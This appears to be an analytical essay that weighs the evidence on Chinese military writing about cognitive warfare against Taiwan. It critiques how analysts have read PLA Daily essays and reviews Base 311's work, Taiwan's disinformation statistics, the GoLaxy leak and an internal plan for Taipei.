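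Lange warns that the PLA often writes about capabilities well beyond those it has, and that it is unclear whether it could use these techniques fully. The description of the articles as "unfiltered" insight into strategic thinking is harder to accept, because they went through editors and, in many cases, funding bodies, and their authors had careers to consider.

### More measured readings

The 2025 essay in Small Wars Journal began with a definition of cognitive war based on messages and other nonviolent methods, which fits most Western theory. After reviewing the literature, its author adopted a broader definition that includes improving the decisions of one's own leaders as well as degrading the enemy's. Chinese authors had written about both, while Western analysts looked mostly at social media. The essay describes Chinese writing on the subject as no less diffuse than Western writing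 on influence operations, but takes the volume of Chinese publications as a sign of interest among China's leaders. Volume is weak evidence of that, because a fashionable subject can fill a theory page without orders from leaders.

Naganuma compares the Chinese essays with Russian practice and NATO research. Russian theorists have "reflexive control", a method of giving opponents specially prepared information so that they freely make the choice Russia wants. Naganuma finds that China has no equally developed scientific theory, despite its long tradition of "attacking the mind". But Chinese researchers have gone further in applying brain science, and the Party has a presence in far more organisations than the Russian state can draw on. Both countries have trouble with foreign languages. Russian state media's machine translations into Nordic and Baltic languages are so easy to recognise that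 Moscow has had to concentrate on Russian speakers there.

NATO-sponsored researchers define cognitive warfare in general terms as an outside power's use of public opinion as a weapon. Naganuma objects that this definition leaves out who is acting and why. It omits, for example, the Party's "united front" work, which tries to win over people outside the Party and to break up or absorb hostile organisations.

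In *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, Takagi (2026) wrote that people often mistake China's cognitive operations for an attempt at dramatic mind control. Takagi had already analysed PLA Daily's military theory essays from 2023 and 2024, in which AI came up often, but mostly in practical roles such as situational awareness, decision support and unmanned weapons. Authors discussed cognitive domain operations mainly as mass persuasion. The main ideas of the 2022 article, intimidating leaders and manipulating them directly, remained largely theoretical.

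This seems to conflict with Naganuma, who stresses how much PLA writers want cognitive operations to contribute to military victory. The two probably differ because they read different essays. Naganuma selected essays about the cognitive domain, many of them from 2022, and looked for their aims. Takagi looked at how the newspaper's theory essays treated AI in the following two years. Mass persuasion can also serve a military aim if it weakens a population's will to resist. Takagi's approach is better for judging which subjects the newspaper emphasizes, because it includes dull essays as well as striking ones.

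### How a reading turns into a plan

Some of the strongest claims come from analysts repeating earlier analysts. In 2019 Beauchamp-Mustafaga, an analyst, summarized cognitive domain operations as warfare moving from the natural and material domains into the human mind. *Taiwan’s Multidomain Cognitive War*, an article on the website of the US Marine Corps University, puts nearly the same words in quotation marks and presents them as the Communist Party's own view. MP-IDSA (2024), an Indian defence institute, repeats the 2019 definition of mind superiority almost word for word. It also presents Zeng and Shi's 2014 book as an account of the PLA's strategy, although they wrote it as professors.

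*China's Chilling Cognitive Warfare Plans*, published in The Diplomat in 2024, draws on Liu Shuguang's essay of 5 October 2022. The headline overstates the essay, which gives a fairly sober definition and discusses the subject's "basic tasks" rather than setting out a plan.

Analysts can also read Western concepts into Chinese ones. Josh Baughman, of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, told The Washington Times (2025) that cognitive warfare aims to influence "how, not what, people think, feel and act". The French officer François du Cluzel had already drawn this distinction in his work for NATO, and Small Wars Journal's essay questions whether it is valid or useful. The distinction also fits Liu's definition poorly, since winning people over largely means changing what they think.

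A more basic difficulty is that Chinese authors devote much of their writing to describing the United States. In *America's Cognitive Warfare Against China*, Crain introduces a 2023 article by Guo Yonghu and Zhang Hanyu, who accuse Washington of attacking China through propaganda, hostile journalism, biased official rhetoric and sensational social media posts, methods that an American summary could just as easily attribute to China.

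The RAND study, for example, reproduces a table by Zhao Guohong and labels it a Chinese military overview of the domains of warfare. Zhao's list of methods includes "mosaic warfare", a term from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and "cooperative engagement capability", the name of a US Navy system. Much of the table is probably a Chinese officer's notes on American ideas. Such notes can still lead to imitation, as Beauchamp-Mustafaga's three phases describe, but an analyst needs separate evidence that the author, or the PLA, wants to copy what the author describes.

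Translators also filter the essays, because they have little reason to spend a week on one about staff procedure. The RAND study opens with Jin Canrong, a Beijing professor who claimed in 2020 that Chinese troops had driven Indian soldiers off a hilltop with a microwave weapon. The claim drew attention abroad after The Times of London translated it. India's army called it baseless, and an Indian military official described it as Chinese psychological warfare.

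### Brain control or command of the mind

The hardest term to translate is 制脑权. Its first character means to control or dominate, the second brain, and the third power or right. A force with 制空权, command of the air, can use the sky and keep the enemy from using it. By analogy, 制脑权 would mean having the advantage in a contest over what people think and decide.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga translated the Chinese term as "mind superiority" in 2019 and "command of the mind" in 2023, both of which keep the military analogy. Takagi's 2022 article uses "control of the brain", which suggests a device that operates a person like a machine. This fits Pang's scenario better than Zeng's propaganda narratives. But the Chinese character does mean "brain", and Guo Yunfei's essay discusses stimulating brains from outside, so the gentler translations can also mislead. PLA authors also use "brain control" to refer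 to linking human brains with machines. Some PLA researchers have begun to write 制认知权, "command of cognition", which Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks fits PLA theory better.

Simpler terms also cause confusion. Naganuma distinguishes five senses of "cognitive space", from sensation to command and control, and Chinese authors use at least three common terms for the cognitive domain. A keyword count therefore depends on which terms the analyst includes. The Small Wars Journal essay cites an August 2022 piece by Yang Cunshe as "Quasi-Cognitive Domain Combat", though Yang was writing about ordinary cognitive domain operations. The "quasi" is probably a misreading of the character 准, which can also mean "accurately".

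Analysts date the concept differently depending on the sources they use. Naganuma dates it to 2015, but the RAND study cites a 2012 book with "cognitive domain operations" in its title by Lu Jixuan, a PLA researcher in Nanjing, and Lange cites Chinese authors who trace the phrase to 2010. Military academics had the idea before PLA Daily wrote about it.

### What the essays can show

Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*, offer a good defence of reading such texts. They hold that a state's military thinking rests on a limited number of shared assumptions about what wins wars, and that a researcher can find these by sorting the claims that recur across many authors. This method does not require any single author to speak for the leadership. If writers who disagree about brain science all assume that faster decisions win battles, that assumption is probably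 widespread. Puranen and Kukkola's Chinese sources, from January 2014 to October 2024, include books, journal articles and PLA Daily commentaries.

The method works particularly well for China, because the Party and the PLA define the official "form of warfare" and authors argue within that definition. Signed essays in the military's newspaper show what an officer may say in public, and a series of them shows which ideas are gaining support. Zeng's phrase, for instance, appeared in an interview in 2014 and was central to an essay by a university president in 2020.

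Puranen and Kukkola also found a limit to this approach in Russia. Before 2022, Russian theorists wrote that information would decide future wars, and that new technology and deception might even make fighting unnecessary. Meanwhile, the Russian armed forces kept developing weapons for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence. The war in Ukraine has since turned Russian thinking back to winning large conventional wars.

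## Do the essays match what the Chinese military builds and does?

PLA authors may be as far removed from what their military does as the Russian theorists were. The first people to check are those responsible for putting the idea into practice, many of whom work at Base 311 (Unit 61716). The Jamestown Foundation's *Exploring Chinese Military Thinking on Social Media Manipulation Against Taiwan* identifies the base as the main Chinese military unit for psychological warfare against Taiwan. Its staff have written about equipment and software in technical journals.

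### What Base 311 wanted

In October 2018, Liu Huiyan and three fellow engineers from Base 311 published an article on equipment for cognitive domain operations in the defence technology journal that later carried the Air Force Early Warning Academy's history of the subject. According to Beauchamp-Mustafaga, they discussed Facebook, Twitter and the messaging app LINE, and wrote that the PLA had done little research on technology for the main social networks. They thought it needed better big data analysis, language processing and deep learning, which it could use to synthesise voices, spread propaganda, gauge users' feelings and plant subliminal messages. They suggested buying or renting equipment from civilian firms to cut costs while keeping the work secret.

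Engineers often list shortcomings to get funding, so the gaps may have been smaller than they implied. Still, in 2018 the PLA's leading unit in this field thought it lacked tools that PLA Daily contributors listed four years later as ordinary means of cognitive operations.

A June 2019 article, whose authors included Base 311 staff, proposed a way to fill one of the gaps. The authors wanted the PLA to replace "sockpuppets" (马甲), the false online identities that people run by hand, with software for "intelligent public opinion guidance". The software would write its own material, adapt it to circumstances and choose when and how to make coordinated posts. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT for another three years, so the authors were describing software they did not yet have.

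Other PLA specialists studied how to pass as locals online. In 2017 a graduate student at the Nanjing Political Institute explained how to post on PTT, a popular Taiwanese bulletin board, by changing mainland sentence structure and vocabulary to resemble Southern Min, which many Taiwanese speak. *Total War on Taipei* (Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga 2026) also reports that in 2018 Base 311 researchers published guides to blending into Facebook groups. PLA Daily's 2022 essays on algorithms and narratives therefore match work that part of the PLA had already been trying to do for about five years.

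### Simulations, headsets and microwaves

Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, where Zeng Huafeng teaches, studied video manipulation in 2010 and 2011, and a December 2011 article proposed imitating the voices of national leaders and battlefield commanders to mislead an enemy's decision-makers. PLA Daily printed an essay on the same use of deepfakes almost ten years later.

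A more recent paper from the university, *A Study on Applying Modeling and Simulation of Cognitive Confrontation* (Li, 2025), describes a planning program that stores strategies for influencing an opponent, simulates their results and scores different combinations. Li reports that the program assembles a combination within one second and that its combinations are 70 per cent more effective than those people put together by hand. The speed is believable, but the 70 per cent figure comes from simulation tests without an actual audience, so it depends on how well the program's assumptions about people match real people.

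Work on the brain has mostly involved the PLA's own personnel. Researchers at the same university studied how subliminal messages might lower soldiers' resistance to indoctrination and tried some of the techniques on students in a class on the three warfares. Naganuma cites a device that the PLA's Space Engineering University developed with Xidian University, a civilian institution, to train special forces in visual perception through a brain-computer interface. Xidian announced in January 2022 that the device had been shown at a military exhibition of teaching innovations. The device is a real product, but it is a training aid and does not approach the "brain control" in the essays' titles.

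The evidence for weapons that act on an enemy's brain is much weaker. Beauchamp-Mustafaga had cited the 2018 illnesses at the American consulate in Guangzhou, which press reports blamed on microwaves, as a possible example. US intelligence agencies later reviewed such cases worldwide, and in March 2023 most of them judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible. In a January 2025 update, five of seven agencies still held that view, while the other two saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had at least developed a device of this kind. Neither assessment supports treating the Guangzhou illnesses as the result of a Chinese cognitive operation.

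### August 2022

The best-documented case of possible cognitive operations began when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. The PLA started large exercises around the island on 4 August. On 8 August, Major General Chen Yu-lin of the Taiwanese defence ministry's Political Warfare Bureau presented a count of "controversial" information that the ministry said had come from the Chinese side since 1 August.

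| Theme | Before the exercises | During the exercises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating an atmosphere of forced unification | 13 | 78 | 91 |
| Attacking the government's authority | 12 | 39 | 51 |
| Disturbing military and civilian morale | 6 | 124 | 130 |
| Total | 31 | 241 | 272 |

The two periods were of similar length, so the flow of messages increased about sevenfold once the exercises began. The share of items about morale also rose, from a fifth beforehand to half during the exercises. We would expect this pattern if someone had timed the messages to go with the ships and missiles, as Wang Zhaowen and Fu Minghua's 2015 definition of cognitive domain operations suggests. Chen concluded that someone had, and the ministry pointed to the 31 early items as a sign that the cognitive operation had started before the military one.

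But the same pattern could arise without a plan. The visit was controversial before Pelosi landed, and Chinese nationalists did not need orders to post about it. Live-fire exercises give people more to post about and give a defence ministry a reason to monitor posts more closely.

Naganuma's examples, which the Taiwan FactCheck Center examined, show how varied the items were. One was a rumour on a Taiwanese forum that Beijing would evacuate its citizens from the island by 8 August, posted with a picture from a Chinese state television news programme that had broadcast no such report. Another was a forged document, supposedly from the US Justice Department's website, which showed a Taiwanese body paying lobbyists about US$3 million in connection with Pelosi. The forger had altered a different filing and added the signature of a real executive at the lobbying firm. Writing in PLA Daily the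 year before, Li Tianxia and Li Zonghui had listed forged handwriting among the uses of AI, but this kind of alteration can be done with ordinary image-editing software.

The third case has a known source, the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, which posted a photograph on the Chinese social network Weibo. It showed a Chinese sailor watching a Taiwanese frigate through binoculars, apparently at close range. The FactCheck Center found signs that someone had composited or retouched the image. Naganuma thinks the PLA wanted to frighten the public and make Taiwan's forces look unable to respond.

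Most of the other senders were anonymous accounts or unidentified groups. Naganuma concludes from the episode that cognitive domain operations have moved from theory into practice. The photograph supports this on a small scale, since a PLA command openly published a picture that seems to have been doctored to influence an audience. The other items show only that someone was doing what the essays describe. The count also does not measure effects, such as how many people saw an item, believed it or lost confidence in the government.

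### Larger counts

Taiwan's National Security Bureau, its main intelligence agency, now publishes much larger figures. It counted more than 19,000 "controversial" messages from 799 abnormal accounts during the PLA's exercises around the island between 29 December 2025 and 2 January 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *CCP paired Taiwan drills with cyberattacks, cognitive warfare* (2026). That is 70 times the ministry's 2022 figure, but the ministry may have counted each rumour once, whereas the bureau counts every post that repeats it.

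The Taipei Times (2026) reports that the bureau recorded 45,590 fake accounts in all of 2025, up from 28,216 a year earlier, and 2.314 million pieces of disinformation, up from 2.159 million. Accounts rose by about 60 per cent and items by only 7 per cent. Operators may be spreading their posts over more accounts to avoid notice, or the bureau may have become better at finding accounts. The bureau passed about 3,200 items, roughly one in 700, to other government agencies for a response.

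The growth is hard to interpret because the bureau's terms are loose. ABC News' *Taiwan says China is redoubling efforts to undermine democracy with disinformation* noted that the 2024 report counted "pieces of controversial information" without defining the phrase, which could cover opinions and awkward facts as well as lies. In May 2026 the bureau's director-general, Tsai Ming-yen, told legislators some of the signs of a suspicious account, including a lack of normal friend connections or mutual followers, the Taipei Times reported. Those signs identify crude accounts but would miss one stolen from a real person. A stolen account has a history and a reputation, which an operator can't get by rewording mainland Mandarin. The bureau says that during the April 2025 exercises, hackers took over more than a dozen accounts on PTT and used them to claim that China had blockaded Taiwan's natural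 gas shipments.

The bureau also says that China uses AI to produce realistic false material and uses big data analysis to deliver it, much as the essays recommend. In April 2026 the Taipei Times reported another 860,000 disputed messages, which the bureau said generative AI had helped to produce. The news reports do not explain how the bureau identified machine-written posts, which is difficult to do from the outside, and they give no figures for views, shares or changes in opinion.

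### Who runs the accounts?

Even where the activity is clearly Chinese, it may not be military. Anonymous Taiwanese national security officials said the Strategic Support Force drove interference in the island's elections of November 2018. Beauchamp-Mustafaga judged that Base 311 was likely responsible for disinformation in that campaign, and noted that its engineers had drafted their equipment article in May and published it in October, just as the interference increased. The timing is suggestive, but journals set their own publication dates, and the engineers complained in the article about a lack of equipment. Other researchers thought the Party's propaganda and United Front departments, or private contractors, might have played a part.

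Naganuma attributes Spamouflage, the best-known Chinese influence network, mainly to the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police, rather than to the PLA. In 2019 the network attacked Hong Kong activists and praised the Chinese authorities. Its record also suggests that output is a poor measure of success. Google, which calls the network Dragonbridge, reported in January 2023 that most of its YouTube channels had no subscribers when Google removed them, and that more than 80 per cent of its videos had fewer than 100 views. Generative AI may have improved the material since then.

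Naganuma describes a second operation, from 2023, in which a city police bureau in Jiangsu province worked with a local office of the internet regulator and a private cybersecurity company. The company had earlier worked for the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. When a contractor serves several agencies, investigators who trace an account to it still do not know which agency ordered the work.

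News reports on the bureau's 2025 findings give different impressions of the military's role. The Taipei Times reported that the internet regulator, the United Front Work Department and the PLA's Cyberspace Force (a successor to the Strategic Support Force) had companies build programs to manage bots and a database of online commentators. Focus Taiwan's *China uses fake news sites, accounts to spread misinformation against Taiwan* (2026) attributes what appears to be the same work to the Central Publicity Department and the Ministry of Public Security, and does not mention the PLA. The bureau's report may name all five bodies.

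### GoLaxy

Much of what outsiders know about the AI tools themselves comes from the internal documents of GoLaxy, a Beijing company. A research institute linked to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010. In September 2025 the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released nearly 400 pages of the documents. According to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), a disgruntled employee seems to have leaked them. Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

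GoLaxy's "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, is close to what the Base 311 authors asked for in 2019. The company wrote that it could follow political debates, profile individuals, produce material tailored to them and respond quickly to opposing arguments. It collected 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese app WeChat and four million posts from X, but only 10,000 from Facebook, which the National Security Bureau considers one of the two main channels for Chinese disinformation in Taiwan. It also said it had profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress.

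GoLaxy's record is less impressive. During the pandemic it used fake Facebook accounts to amplify Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policies, with little apparent result. It identified some 180,000 Twitter accounts in connection with Hong Kong's 2020 security law and spread messages playing down opposition to it. In December 2023, before Taiwan's presidential election, it recommended messages that would exploit divisions among voters. The Times could not establish whether GoPro ever generated and distributed propaganda automatically, and former US officials saw no evidence that GoLaxy had run operations in the United States.

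Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, the Vanderbilt researchers who brought the documents to light, were less cautious than the Times and wrote that AI-driven propaganda was already "operational". Benson had been very sceptical at first, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. The Times' reporting is the safer guide, because many of the boldest statements in the documents are the company's claims about its own product. GoLaxy denies building a bot network and says it has no affiliation with any government body, but it removed references to its national security work from its website after the Times contacted it.

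Former US officials told the Times that American agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work for the Ministry of State Security and internal security agencies. The evidence that it worked for the military, which matters more for the PLA's essays, is weaker. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, write only that the firm "claims" to have worked for military institutions, and Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government controls it directly. GoLaxy, a Chinese supplier, was developing the kind of system Base 311 wanted to buy or rent, but these sources don't show that Base 311 bought it.

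Hardware may also hold such firms back. Benson and Goldstein examined a leak from Geedge Networks, a maker of censorship and surveillance systems that was also spun off from the Academy. In 2024 the company's researchers discussed a shortage of the processors that run large AI models, then turned towards older methods that needed less computing power.

### A plan for Taipei

If PLA Daily's essays were written mainly to impress foreigners, the PLA's internal journals would probably read differently. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga allow a rare comparison by describing a March 2025 article in Military Art, a journal that the Central Military Commission oversees and that officially circulates only within the military. Among its authors, they name Li Hengrui and Cheng Jinming, researchers at the Academy of Military Science, and Wang Haiyuan, who teaches at a college of the People's Armed Police.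 The article is about "all-domain megacity incapacitation warfare" against Taipei.

Their plan has three parts. A blockade would stop supplies and information from reaching the city. Precise strikes and special forces would kill commanders and destroy airport runways, electrical substations and sewage plants, but spare power stations and reservoirs that an occupier would need. Cognitive attacks would use recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to shut soldiers and civilians into separate "information bubbles". "Information munitions" hidden in videos and images on platforms such as Meta and TikTok would wear down their will to resist. The authors call these cognitive attacks the "optimal means" of taking Taipei.

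Much of this also appears in PLA Daily, including the deepfakes, the algorithms and the reliance on civilians to deliver the message. Military researchers evidently use these ideas when they write for each other, so the ideas are not only meant for the public. But the internal article is much more specific about violence. It calls for breaking a population's will with a siege and missiles as well as messages, whereas PLA Daily's contributors often write about making an enemy submit without a fight. The article's approach fits Naganuma's emphasis on military victory.

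The plan calls for jamming communications, attacking social media services and destroying substations, but it also relies on social media to persuade the people of Taipei to give up. Residents without electricity or a phone signal will not see the deepfake. The PLA could send its messages first and cut the network later, or leave some channels open, but it would have to choose which effect it wanted at each stage.

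Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga say the concept is not doctrine. They think American and Taiwanese analysts should take it seriously because of the journal that published it, the authors' positions and its fit with China's strategy of mobilising the whole nation for war. These are good reasons to think senior officers will read about the concept, but not that they will adopt it. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga acknowledge that the coordination it requires between soldiers and civilians does not yet exist.

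To judge adoption, they suggest watching whether investment in cognitive warfare continues and whether the concept appears in exercises aimed at Taiwan. The exercise at the end of 2025 came with an AI-generated video of advanced weapons targeting the island, according to FDD (2026), an American think tank. That resembles the PLA's older publicity more than the Military Art plan. Before 2019, its air force tried to intimidate Taiwan with reportedly fake pictures of H-6K bombers flying near the island's mountains. A better sign of adoption would be an exercise in which commanders had to decide which of Taipei's networks to cut and which to keep open for their own messages.
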